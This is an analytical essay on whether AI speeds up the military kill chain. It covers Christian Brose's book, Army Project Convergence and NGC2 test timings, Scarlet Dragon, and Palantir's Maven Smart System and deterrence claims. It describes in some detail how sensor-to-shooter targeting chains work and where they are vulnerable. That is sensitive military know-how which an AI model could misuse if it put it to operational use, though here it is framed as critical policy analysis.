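# Christian Brose, Palantir and Anduril on speeding up the kill chain with AI

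## What a kill chain is, and what Christian Brose and Anduril argue

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which a military finds a target and strikes it. The term is common in the armed forces, but few people outside them had heard it when Christian Brose, a former Senate aide, published *The Kill Chain: Defending America in the Future of High-Tech Warfare* in 2020. Brose argues that in a war between major powers, the side that understands, decides and acts faster will have the advantage, and that artificial intelligence and networks of cheap machines make this speed possible. He is now president of Anduril, a company that builds such machines. Leaders of Palantir, whose platform underlies the Pentagon's targeting software, make related claims. People often conflate the question of whether AI shortens the path from detection to strike with the question of whether a shorter path wins wars.

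### The basic terms

A truck carrying a ballistic missile leaves a tunnel, parks, fires and drives off. To hit it, an opponent has to spot the truck, recognise it as a launcher, fix its position, pick a weapon within range, get permission, fire and check the result. The US Congressional Budget Office lists much the same steps in a definition of the kill chain that the Japanese air force officer Sakata (2021) cites in his summary *The Kill Chain*. Brose cuts them to three: understanding what is happening, deciding what to do, and acting to achieve an objective. His version also includes non-lethal actions, such as jamming the launcher's radio. He says these are more common than lethal ones, as Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon comptroller, notes in The National Interest's *The Book That Reveals Why America Could Lose World War III* (2020).

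A battle network is the set of sensors, communications, command posts and weapons that carry out a kill chain. For the launcher, the network might consist of a satellite, a data link, a headquarters and a ship carrying missiles.

Sensor-to-shooter time runs from the sensor's detection of the target to the firing of a weapon. Some people also include the weapon's flight time, which makes a big difference at long range. Suppose the launcher stays parked for 30 minutes after the satellite sees it (its dwell time), the headquarters takes 20 minutes to fire, and the missile flies for 15. The missile lands at minute 35, after the launcher has left. If the headquarters needs only 5 minutes, the missile lands at minute 20 and hits. So the strike works when sensor-to-shooter time plus flight time is shorter than dwell time, and AI mostly affects sensor-to-shooter time. This calculation leaves out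 whether the data link still works once the enemy starts jamming it, and whether the ship has enough missiles to hit dozens more launchers.

The terms "OODA loop" and "theory of victory" concern whole wars. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, used "OODA loop" for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Whoever goes through it faster leaves the opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. A theory of victory is an account of why a given way of fighting should achieve the aims of a war. For example, a military might claim that its kill chain can hit any launcher within twenty minutes, and that the enemy government will therefore call off its invasion. The second claim is a theory of victory and needs a separate argument.

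### Brose and his employer

According to the U.S. Congress' *Witness Biographies* (2020), Brose wrote speeches for two secretaries of state, advised Senator John McCain from 2009 to 2014, and was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee from 2015 to 2018, where he managed the passage of four of the annual laws that set defence policy. He joined Anduril in 2018 and was its head of strategy when the book appeared. His duties as president include business development and government relations, according to CEPA's *Christian Brose*.

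Brose therefore gains if the Pentagon takes his advice, and he has been open about wanting the sales. Two months before the book came out, Brose (2020) told a House task force in *Testimony of Christian Brose* that revenue is what innovative defence companies most need from the government, and that Congress and the Pentagon should "buy more" of what those companies were already building.

Brose says the worry behind his book predates his job at Anduril. In Brookings' *The Future of High-Tech Warfare* (2020), the transcript of a panel on the book, he traces it to his Senate years and to a briefing, around 2017, that he and McCain set up to show senators how the United States matched up against China. But he wrote the essay that preceded the book, his testimony and the book while working at Anduril, and all three recommend the kind of product that Anduril sells. That does not make the argument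 wrong, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell such products.

### The argument of the book

Brose's first complaint is that the Pentagon thinks in terms of platforms, meaning individual ships, aircraft and vehicles, and modernises by buying better versions of them. The alternative is to link sensors and weapons into one fast network. Brose (2019), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, the *Foreign Affairs* essay that preceded the book, traces this idea to Soviet planners of the 1980s. American officials then promoted it as "network-centric warfare", "transformation" and the "third offset strategy", but kept spending on the old platforms.

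Brose says the result is a set of separate, slow kill chains. The aircraft that spots the launcher may be unable to send the launcher's position to the ship that could hit it, so people transfer the data by hand. In Clark's *Transcript* (2020), the record of a Hudson Institute discussion between the defence analyst Bryan Clark and Brose, Brose says that tens of thousands of people in the US military do nothing but process and pass on what sensors collect.

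China, meanwhile, built weapons to break those chains. In a second statement to Congress, *Testimony of Christian Brose* (2023), Brose used the Chinese military's term for this approach, "systems destruction warfare". It relies on long-range missiles and sensors that can destroy America's few large platforms and leave its forces unable to see or communicate. He reports in the book that in a decade of US war games against China "we have lost almost every single time", a line Hammes (2021) quotes in his review, *The Kill Chain*. Brose's example of speed is Russia, and he measures it from detection to destruction. In Ukraine after 2014, he writes in the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Russian rocket artillery destroyed Ukrainian troops only minutes after drones first detected them.

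Brose proposes using AI to catch up. A computer on the drone itself could recognise the launcher and send only its type and position, instead of sending video for analysts to watch. Brose often points out that civilian technology can already do this sort of thing. He says a computer that Nvidia sells for self-driving cars is 800 times as powerful as the one in the F-35 fighter.

Brose uses "human command" to mean delegation. He told Clark that autonomy describes a relationship between a person who hands over a task and whoever or whatever performs it, and that a military should come to trust a machine as it does a subordinate, through training, testing and clear limits. A commander might order a group of drones to search one valley for launchers for six hours and to strike nothing else. The commander would be responsible for that order, while the drones would divide the valley among themselves.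 Each "unmanned" aircraft now needs many people to run it, and Brose wants one person to command many machines instead. He does not rule out autonomous weapons. According to Hammes, Brose's standard is that they make better decisions than people do under the stress of combat. That standard is lower than perfection, but it is hard to measure.

Brose's argument depends on the number of weapons as much as on software. He would replace a few costly platforms with many cheap ones that the military can accept losing. If an enemy needs more time and money to destroy a system than the United States needs to replace it, the United States wins over time. An aircraft carrier fails that test badly against a missile costing a few million dollars, while a small drone boat may pass it. Brose admits that the total cost would still be high because the military would buy so many systems.

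All this serves a smaller goal than the one the Pentagon is used to. In "Defense Without Dominance", one of the book's last chapters, Brose argues that the United States should stop trying to regain control of the western Pacific and settle for denying control to China. It would place forces near the likely battlefield in advance, rely more on allies, and try to make an attack look hopeless. At Brookings, Brose called each day of kept peace "victory". His theory of victory is deterrence by denial, which holds that Chinese leaders will not start an invasion they expect to fail. Faster kill chains contribute to that expectation, but it is less clear whether they would be enough to create it, and Brose offers little evidence about how Chinese leaders judge an invasion's chances.

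### Speed alone, or speed with numbers

Some readers took Brose to mean that the faster side wins. According to Hammes, Brose's central thesis is that the side with "the fastest, most effective kill chain" wins. The publisher encourages that reading in its summary of Brose's *The kill chain* (2020), where it says the future of war depends on buying "faster, better kill chains".

Brose argues for numbers and resilience as well as speed. In the Hudson discussion, Clark asked whether cheap autonomous systems were for wars of attrition, in which one side sends waves of robots at the other. Brose first said the real opportunity was "getting mass back on our side". He then called the ability to operate faster "another critical component", and ended by saying that having more systems on the battlefield than the enemy was "nothing to scoff at". He also wants networks with no central hub, so that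 losing one satellite or headquarters does not stop the rest. Sukman (2021), in his review *The Kill Chain*, takes the main point to be that each side must keep its own kill chain while breaking the other's, which would make a slower chain more useful than a faster one if only the slower one survived the first day.

Part of the case does rest on speed, and that part is closest to Boyd. In the 2020 testimony, Brose wants US forces to understand, decide and act so much better, faster and at such larger scales "that we shatter their ability to keep up". He told Clark that enough simultaneous dilemmas would fracture an enemy's ability to make decisions. The aim here is to disrupt the opposing commander's thinking, which goes well beyond hitting launchers before they move. An airman's blog review, *Observations*, says that Brose takes the OODA loop from Boyd without credit and shortens it to understand,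 decide and act. The two are plainly similar, but a blog post is weak evidence of borrowing, and the military already used the phrase "kill chain".

Evidence for the fracturing effect is thin too. Clark mentioned war games in which players liked to keep the enemy busy with masses of cheap systems while a few others struck its command posts and long-range sensors. He gave no results except that the players found this combination helpful. The combination also depends on numbers as much as on tempo.

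Brose argues that speed helps to win when it comes with numbers, a network that survives attack, and new ways of fighting. He says the least about new ways of fighting. He told the Brookings panel that he did not know the right answers and that the military would have to find them by experiment. He proposes a yearly contest, with real money attached, over specific problems such as defending a forward base from a large missile attack. CNA (2021), a research organisation that hosted him, reports that he likes to draw a comparison with *Moneyball*, the story of a baseball team that stopped paying for admired players and paid for whatever won games.

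### What reviewers accepted and disputed

Hardly anyone disputed Brose's diagnosis. Justin Lynch, who reviewed the book for the Modern War Institute at West Point, agreed that American kill chains often fail to connect and are slow when they do. Cook (2020), in his review *The Kill Chain*, wanted the book to be standard reading for defence scholars and officers. Zakheim found that its account of Pentagon inertia matched his own years there.

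Brose's remedy was less well received. Sukman objected that Brose asks for drones and AI without a tested concept for using them, and cited Future Combat Systems, an Army modernisation programme, as a warning about moving too fast. Brose's yearly contests partly answer this objection, since they would test systems before the military bought them at scale. But using contests to find a concept implies that nobody has one yet, which supports Sukman's point.

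Mitchell White, a former Army officer, found a contradiction in Brose's idea of defence without dominance. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Kill Chain* (2021), he points out that Brose wants large forces, and eventually factories, close to China. White considers this expeditionary warfare under another name, and says it would require control of the surrounding air, land and networks. His objection is half right. It is weaker for the forces, because those already in place to stop an invasion differ from those that arrive months later to reverse one, and Brose thinks the second kind is obsolete. It is stronger for the factories, which cannot move and, by Brose's own account of Chinese missiles, would be among the easier targets. Brose gives no good answer to this problem in the book.

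Other objections are about what the book leaves out. Hammes names strategy, resources, operational concepts and training. Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official on the Brookings panel, wanted more about people, and Brose replied that he had left the subject out because it needed its own book. Karlin also thought him "shockingly optimistic" about reform. He proposes redirecting about 5 percent of the defence budget, almost $40 billion a year, to new systems, but she remembered a shift of perhaps 2 percent feeling like a huge win. Hammes goes further and says Brose offers nothing to change Congress's incentives. That seems unfair, because Edgar Palomino, in American University's *Book Review*, lists several such proposals from the book, including basing new systems in the districts that would lose the old ones.

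Lynch raises the most serious objection on the question of victory. He writes that if the United States had built Brose's military in the 1990s, it might have beaten Saddam Hussein's army even faster in 2003 and then made the same political mistakes. This point holds even though Lynch overstates Brose's view, reading him as treating kill chains as the only thing that decides military success. The Hudson discussion shows that Brose doesn't go that far.

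### From command and control to factories

Brose's emphasis has since changed. In 2020 he told Congress that America's advantage "will be all about command and control". In the 2023 testimony he did not use the phrase "kill chain". He asked for a "Moneyball Military" of many cheap systems and "the digital means of integrating them", and most of what he said about speed was about how soon factories could deliver.

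By June 2026, Brose was talking mainly about production. *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* (Stassis, 2026) reports his remarks at a *Washington Post* event. He said that in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, US forces fired "eight to 10 years of Tomahawk production in a few weeks". The Tomahawk is a costly long-range cruise missile, and the article gives neither the number fired nor the production rate behind Brose's figure. Brose said American and Israeli strikes had done enormous damage, but "Iran's still in the fight" because of cheap drones and similar weapons. He called for weapons that workers with little training can assemble with simple tools, at ten or twenty times the present scale, and pointed to Anduril's new 5-million-square-foot plant in Columbus, Ohio. He added that the government should also keep buying the expensive missiles.

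Palmer Luckey, Anduril's co-founder, made a similar case that autumn. Terrill (2026), in *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*, quotes him asking for missiles that car factories can make and aircraft that tractor factories can make, as in the Second World War. Luckey still wants the network, with every sensor being "a sensor for every effector" (an effector is a weapon or anything else that acts on a target), and Anduril is a lead contractor for NGC2, the Army's new command software and network. But he thinks everyone already agrees about the network, and that he differs from others on the design of industry. His opinion carries official weight because he co-leads Project Meridian, a 120-day Pentagon study of future weapons and battlefields. His company also sells weapons to the Pentagon.

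Most of this extends the book. In the 2019 essay Brose already wanted a force that could replace its losses faster than the enemy and "sustain a fight until it wins by attrition", and the forward factories that White criticised are in the book itself. But in 2020 the limit Brose worried about was the time people take to turn data into a decision, and now it is the number of weapons left after the first weeks of fighting. This in effect revises the 2020 claim that advantage would be "all about" command and control, though he has not presented it as a revision. The Iran campaign gives him one reason for the change, and the Ohio plant's need for orders gives him another.

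## What Army exercises measured

In August 2020 the US Army began Project Convergence, a series of experiments that link sensors to weapons through shared software. They test the speed of the kill chain, which is the part of Brose's argument that is easiest to time. The best-known result is a reduction from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Something like this happened on a test range in Arizona, but officials have given several versions of the figure, which start and stop timing at different points. The most quoted version comes from the least realistic exercise in the series.

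### The chain at Yuma

The first exercise ran at Yuma Proving Ground from 11 August to 18 September 2020, and the Army staged demonstrations for senior visitors on 21 and 23 September. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes one engagement from start to finish. A low-orbit satellite photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state. There Prometheus, an AI program still in development, combined the sensor data and picked out targets. The targets in this phase represented anti-aircraft missile launchers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield*, and an operator at the ground station sent the target message to Yuma.

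The target then appeared on a digital map of friendly and enemy forces. FIRESTORM, a program in that map, weighed the terrain, the available weapons, their distance and other threats, and recommended a long-range cannon. Operators approved the choice with a few clicks, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the exercise, said a person approved each target before anyone fired.

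FIRESTORM also kept two units from firing at the same target, which operators otherwise had to prevent by telephone. Avoiding these calls probably accounts for a good part of the time saved. Prometheus was less mature; its accuracy was still improving, and operators sometimes sent a drone to confirm its findings. In other runs, a Gray Eagle drone recognised the target with its onboard computer, so it didn't have to send raw data back for analysis. Brose recommends this design.

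Some links were cruder. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that one satellite terminal produced eight-digit grid coordinates while the artillery software required ten digits, so a soldier had to "go in there and add a zero". This made the coordinates long enough for the software but did not make them more precise.

### Where the 20 seconds comes from

General John Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, gave the figure of under 20 seconds before the demonstrations took place. Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds* quotes him as saying the Army has "some success" in getting from satellite to shots fired in that time, and describes the exercise as still to come. But *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (Lacdan, 2020) dates Murray's briefing to 10 September, when the teams had already been at Yuma for a month, and reports that the coming demonstrations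 had to meet a standard of under 20 seconds.

The other candidate is a set of live firings at Grafenwoehr in Germany that February and March, where the U.S. Army used satellites to find targets for its artillery. Murray mentioned this work to the Defense Writers Group (2020) in May but gave no sensor-to-shooter time. In July, C4ISRNET's *Army on path to use space sensors to help guns* (2020) reported that the team would next look for ways to shorten that time. So the figure most likely comes from rehearsals at Yuma in August or early September, though Murray did not say which test he meant.

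The demonstrations partly support Brose's claims. Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* reported that a chain from satellite to howitzer took "less than one minute" on 21 September. Two days later, Roque of Janes judged in *Lessons learned* that the Army had "seemingly achieved" its goal of 20 seconds. Developers were more careful than the headlines, telling Fox News that the process had gone from as much as 20 minutes to as little as 20 seconds in some cases, a comparison of the slowest old chain with the fastest new one.

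Two more accounts measure different intervals. A U.S. Army article credits FIRESTORM with getting data back to the soldier in 32 seconds, compared with almost 20 minutes for older technology. In *Project Convergence*, a discussion at the Washington think tank CSIS after the 2021 exercise, Lieutenant General James Richardson gave a baseline of about 14 minutes, the average time at the Army's National Training Center in California from when a soldier sees the opposing force until rounds land on it.

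| Account | Clock starts | Clock stops | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray, in Breaking Defense | Satellite or drone detects target | Artillery opens fire | Tens of minutes (to impact) | Under 20 seconds |
| Officials, in C4ISRNET | Sensor collects data | Weapon receives order to fire | 20 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Stars and Stripes, 21 September | Satellite spots target | Howitzer fires | Tens of minutes | Under 1 minute |
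| U.S. Army, on FIRESTORM | Not stated | Data reaches soldier | Almost 20 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Richardson, at CSIS | Soldier sees target | Rounds land | About 14 minutes | "Seconds" |

Richardson's comparison is the hardest to accept as it stands. C4ISRNET reports that in the engagement described above, the shell's flight took longer than everything from identifying the target to sending the order. Even at an average speed of 600 metres a second, a shell needs 67 seconds to cover 40 kilometres, so a chain that ends when rounds land could not have taken 20 seconds at that range. Richardson's "after" figure either leaves out the flight or refers to much shorter shots.

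His baseline is still the better of the two figures because it is an average from regular training, while the officials quoted on the 20-minute figure never explain how it was measured. But the figures are for different kill chains, one with a soldier watching a valley and the other with a satellite feeding a ground station, and a proper comparison would time the same chain twice.

All the timings with a stated start begin when a sensor picks up the target, which makes satellite targeting look faster than it is. Gary Lambert, who led the data analysis in 2021, said at the CSIS event that satellites were hard to keep in the right place and that users might have to wait for one to come round again. None of the figures include that wait, which could easily be longer than all the time FIRESTORM saves.

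### Misfires and helpers

Lacdan describes the format of the demonstrations as two sensors, two shooters and two targets, and Stars and Stripes reports that the targets were mock-ups. *The most important thing the Army is doing* (Schauer, 2020) reports that set-up and testing took six weeks, during which more than 900 people came to Yuma. Coffman told Schauer that programmers sat next to operators and rewrote the code on the spot "until we got what we wanted". In *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (Lacdan, 2020), Coffman says that passing satellite data to weapons looked simple but had taken weeks of hard coding, and that the network the Army built for the event was "not going to be sufficient to scale".

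Roque saw multiple misfires during the demonstrations on 23 September and heard people at the base start to ask whether the network was the single point of failure. The Army acknowledged in its own account that the demonstrations did not hit all their targets, but it did not say how many they missed. Coffman responded that the team had come to speed up information between sensor and weapon, and that this was never a precision-firing exercise. That fairly describes the experiment's purpose, but it also means that the 20-second figure comes from runs that worked, and the Army gave no success rate.

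### What the saved minutes are worth

American Legion's *Creating a 'kill web'* reports that at the 2024 exercise, Major John Donaho gave the example of a target with a dwell time of only 10 or 20 minutes, which leaves no time for "15 telephone operators" to pass a message up and back down. The calculation that follows is based on his example, but its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any exercise.

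Suppose targets stay put for an average of 10 minutes after detection, and that their dwell times follow an exponential distribution, so a target still in place is equally likely to leave in any given minute, however long it has been there. Suppose also that the shell flies for 1 minute. The chance that the target is still there when the shell lands is exp(−t/10), where t is the number of minutes from detection to impact.

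| Time from detection to firing | Time to impact (t) | Chance the target is still there |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 21 minutes | 12% |
| 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 67% |
| 20 seconds | 1.33 minutes | 88% |
| 2 seconds | 1.03 minutes | 90% |

Cutting targeting time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds makes a huge difference here, but cutting it further to 2 seconds adds less than three percentage points, because the shell's flight then takes up most of the total time. Most of the gain comes from getting down to three minutes. Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* reports that some Russian artillery crews could already target Ukrainian positions within three minutes of spotting them, without an advanced targeting network.

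The result depends heavily on dwell time. If targets stay for only 2 minutes on average, cutting the chain from 20 seconds to 2 seconds raises the chance from 51% to 60%, which might be worth paying for. For a fixed building, the chance is 100% in every row, regardless of speed.

If the 20-second chain works three times out of four, its chance of catching the target falls to about 66%, roughly the same as for a three-minute chain that always works. Judging what the Army gained at Yuma therefore requires the failure rate and the dwell times of real targets as well as the 20-second figure. A test range can provide the failure rate but not the dwell times, because mock-ups have no crews to decide when to leave, and crews who know that shells arrive within two minutes will probably move sooner.

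### Bigger exercises with fewer numbers

The 2021 exercise was much harder. It had 27 links between sensors and weapons, up from six the year before, and tested 110 technologies from all the services, according to Breaking Defense's *At Project Convergence, Army ‘struggling’ to see joint battlefield*. Soldiers took over much of the work scientists had done in 2020. The Army also dropped the live demonstration for reporters, so outsiders could not time the exercise themselves.

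The main problems in 2021 were with sharing information and had little to do with how fast a computer can pick a weapon. Murray had expected a shared picture of the battlefield to be the easiest part, but it was the hardest, because a commander would have needed four screens to get one. Colonel Toby Magsig, who directed the exercise, said at the CSIS event that on some days the units' automatic reports of their own positions used 96 percent of the bandwidth. The services also had no common message format for reporting that a target was already destroyed. Without one, he warned, an algorithm could use up the munitions by firing at wreckage, and a faster kill chain would presumably use them up sooner.

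The teams practised with degraded communications on Fridays, and at various points the organisers cut off GPS, satellite links and parts of the radio spectrum. Richardson admitted that this "did have an effect" and made it a priority for the following year. None of the officials on the panel gave a sensor-to-shooter time for those Fridays, which would have been more informative than a time for a day with normal communications.

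In 2024 Alex Miller, a technology adviser to the Army's chief of staff, claimed a larger cut, a "two orders of magnitude reduction at times" in the delay between a sensor and someone who could act on the target. American Legion reports that he and Coffman declined to give timings because they did not want to help adversaries. That is a reasonable worry, but it makes the claim hard to interpret. A hundredfold cut from 20 minutes would leave 12 seconds, barely better than the 20 seconds left by the sixtyfold cut of 2020. A hundredfold cut from 20 seconds would leave a fifth of a second, too short for anyone to approve a strike. Defense One takes Miller to mean the speed at which data reaches weapons crews, compared with the first Project Convergence. If so, the measured time may not include the human decision.

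Miller also said that part of the gain came from simpler procedures. The Army stopped over-classifying data, so soldiers could send it to allies and other services without a person in between. It also replaced PowerPoint slides with a shared task board, and neither change requires AI.

### NGC2 meets an opposing force

NGC2 is the Army's attempt to give whole divisions the kind of connection that engineers built by hand at Yuma. It has four layers: applications, shared data, computing hardware, and radio and satellite links. Anduril built one prototype for the 4th Infantry Division, and Lockheed Martin built another for the 25th.

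In an early drill in 2025, a howitzer crew tried the new artillery software against the system it is meant to replace. The gun was ready to fire before the crew had finished digging it in, according to Army Times' *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (2025). The bottleneck had moved to the digging, which software cannot shorten. That December, an officer of the division told The Washington Times (2025) that strike decisions had gone "from minutes to, right now, seconds". The old figure was again 20 minutes, here an upper limit for confirming that airspace, troops and weapon were ready. The artillery software could not yet calculate all the missions required, according to the same article.

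The largest test came in July 2026 at Fort Irwin in California. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some 10,000 people from US and allied forces and industry took part over ten days, with 90 technologies. In 2020 Stars and Stripes wrote that it could be a decade before soldiers at a training centre used anything like FIRESTORM, so this was quick. It was also a far better test than Yuma, because the division faced an opposing force that was trying to beat it.

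Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the division, called NGC2 "functional but not optimized". DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), written by a reporter who spent four days there, says soldiers liked the live tracking of friendly units and some of the AI applications. Soldiers also reported that hardware overheated, and some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. They said connections dropped fairly often and some applications lacked data they needed.

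The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the official statement after the event, says that NGC2 has shortened the "digital kill chain", but it gives no times and does not compare the division with one that fought the same opponent using the old software. Fort Irwin is one of the few places where the Army could run that comparison, which would be the closest thing to evidence on whether a faster force wins. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, treated the question as settled, saying in the same statement that whichever side senses, processes and strikes fastest "wins".

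The Army had already picked Anduril in June to lead the shared data layer, with Palantir as a partner (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). DefenseScoop reports that this falls under a ten-year contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion, and that Lockheed now helps implement Anduril's product. On 30 September the Army awarded Anduril $162.8 million to begin extending the system to I Corps, which covers the Indo-Pacific, with options that could bring the total to $1.8 billion over five years (Ceder, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system*, 2026). Nine companies then shared $93.6 million for applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026).

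*Army Modernization*, an August 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal year 2032. The Army has no detailed schedule of which units come when, and no cost estimate for the life of the whole programme. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone costs over $1 billion, and the Army requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026. Nearly nine-tenths of that request was for computing hardware, radios and satellite links, and only about $355 million was for the data and application layers. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to produce the schedule and the estimate.

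GAO reported that the Army's evaluators found the radios and links "resilient and effective" in an exercise in early 2026, but had not stressed them to full capacity. The evaluators postponed a closer look at how the data layer works with the cloud when communications are poor, and a study of how well the system would survive new threats. Anduril did run its system through simulated cyber and electronic attacks that May, according to Ceder. The Army declared NGC2 ready to scale and signed the I Corps contract before the end of its planned tests, which were scheduled through November 2026.

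### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began its Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2020 as a table-top game in a headquarters basement and now holds them three times a year, according to the U.S. Army's *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*. The corps used them to develop the Maven Smart System, the targeting software built on Palantir's platform. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

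A hundredfold saving in staff would be valuable even if strikes came no faster. A small cell is easier to hide and move, and it addresses Brose's complaint about how many people the military ties up in handling sensor data. But the evidence behind the numbers is limited. Probasco's team relied mostly on interviews with people who built or used the system, and watched one development exercise. The study does not define "performance", and its author considered details of how the system works unsuitable for publication. The 2003 cell was also choosing real targets in a war, while the corps's exercises progress from simulations to live fire at practice targets.

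Army leaders want to go further and reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. If 20 people split these decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Exercises with practice targets can measure whether a cell keeps up that pace, but they test its judgement poorly because nobody dies when it makes a wrong choice on a range.

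## What Palantir's leaders claim, and what its software did in war

American forces first used the algorithms of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, in war in December 2017. They relied on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of that programme, when they attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska, give their own theory of why such software matters, which concerns deterrence more than speed. The Iran war is decent evidence of how many targets US forces can process with Maven, but much weaker evidence of how the software affects a war's outcome. It barely tests the theory of deterrence, because the United States and Israel started the war.

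### Software as the new deterrent

In an adapted excerpt from the book, Karp and Zamiska partly credit American military supremacy for the absence of war between great powers since 1945. They call the nuclear bomb the deterrent of the last century and think software will be the deterrent of this one. In their view, AI will drive the decisive wars of the future, and aircraft carriers and fighter jets will become "accessories" to it. They argue that rivals will build software for the battlefield "whether or not we do", so the United States needs a new Manhattan Project, in which the state and the software industry work together as the state and physicists did on the atomic bomb.

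The engineers who could build these weapons are often unwilling to. Karp and Zamiska's main example is Google, where more than 3,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven. Google withdrew and Palantir took its place. In their book, Karp and Zamiska reply to such employees that Silicon Valley grew up on military money and has an "affirmative obligation" to help defend the country.

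Brose wants Chinese leaders to expect that an invasion of Taiwan would fail, and faster kill chains are one means to that end. Karp and Zamiska put more weight on fear. One of their book's epigraphs is the strategist Thomas Schelling's line "The power to hurt is bargaining power", which describes deterrence by punishment. A fast kill chain could help with either kind of deterrence, but an army can't measure an enemy's fear the way it can time a kill chain on a test range. A government may still attack because it doesn't know how good the other side's software is, or because it is willing to take the losses.

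The comparison with the bomb also has problems. A nuclear test shows everyone what the weapon does, but a military can hardly prove that its targeting software is better without using it, and using it helps rivals find countermeasures. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Alex Karp's War for the West*, Karp and Zamiska say a weapon in an ethical society's hands will deter only if it is "far more powerful" than the enemy's. If rivals are certain to build AI weapons, a lead that large may not last. Nuclear deterrence survived the loss of America's lead because each side could still destroy the other after being attacked, and software has no obvious equivalent. A nuclear-armed state that was losing to better software would also still have its warheads.

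In April 2026, seven weeks into the Iran war, Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on X. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, reported that the post had 32 million views within days and interpreted its passage on AI weapons as aimed at reluctant employees. In the summary, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Palantir asserts that "a new era of deterrence built on A.I. is set to begin" but gives no evidence. Its seventh point is that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, "we should build it; and the same goes ...", while the country goes on debating whether military action abroad is right. This treats whether a weapon is good and whether a war is wise as separate questions, but Palantir's leaders don't always keep them separate when they talk about Maven.

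### How reviewers took the book

Two hostile reviews describe Karp and Zamiska's book as marketing. The New Republic calls it "a gussied-up exercise in industry P.R." and ties it to Palantir's share price. In February 2025 the company was worth about half as much as the five largest traditional defence contractors combined, on about 1 percent of their revenue, a valuation that depends on convincing investors about its future. The reviewer accepts that Cold War defence spending built Silicon Valley, but says Karp and Zamiska assume the duty they claim to derive from this. Laleh Khalili, in the London Review of Books, says the book "effectively serves as a sales brochure". She also quotes General William Westmoreland, who predicted in 1969 that forces would soon find and target enemies "almost instantaneously" through data links and computers, and that the automated battlefield was no more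 than ten years away.

Anna Gát defends Karp and Zamiska's book in Quillette's *How Alex Karp Defeated European Defeatism*. She thinks more efficient and precise warfare puts fewer people at risk, and that the two men are right to seek peace through deterrence even if doing so speeds up an arms race. James Mattis, the retired Marine general and former defence secretary, calls the book essential in a publisher's blurb. This praise is mostly for the book's moral and political case.

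It is as fair to accuse Palantir's leaders of salesmanship as it was to accuse Brose, but a better reason to doubt their claim about deterrence is that it is so hard to test. If China never invades Taiwan, Palantir can credit AI, but others can just as easily credit a different cause.

Karp also makes the speed claim. In March 2026, he said that America's ability to target "more precisely, more accurately, more quickly" had changed the way war is fought, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026). Someone could measure the precision, accuracy and speed of targeting.

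### How the Maven Smart System works

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher leaving a tunnel. The Maven Smart System first combines that image on a single map with drone video, radar, intercepted signals, the positions of friendly forces and other data. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such tools, people spent 97 percent of their time collecting the data and 3 percent analysing it.

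Computer-vision models then search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a launcher. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. Next, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike, and the operator can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A person picks one and orders the strike in the same program. Afterwards the operator uses drone or satellite feeds to check what the weapon hit.

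Palantir representatives told Janes in May 2026 that the company's platform can automate the process so that a person only has to approve the target, while the software makes every other connection between sensor and weapon. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in Britain, said that a human stays in the loop but that the system adapts to what the military requires. The customer therefore decides how much time that person has and what other evidence they see.

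Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that identifying a target, choosing a course of action and carrying it out used to involve "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. He said one system now does it all. The old process could take hours, but Stanley gives no time for either method in the remarks CSIS quotes. He also told Palantir's conference that the project's first hypothesis, that soldiers would benefit as soon as they had AI, had failed. According to Pirate Wires, the models could recognise cars and people, but the military was still working with whiteboards, slides and email. "The real issue is workflow," Stanley said. This is close to Brose's complaint about people passing data by hand, and it suggests that much of the gain comes from joining databases, which isn't AI.

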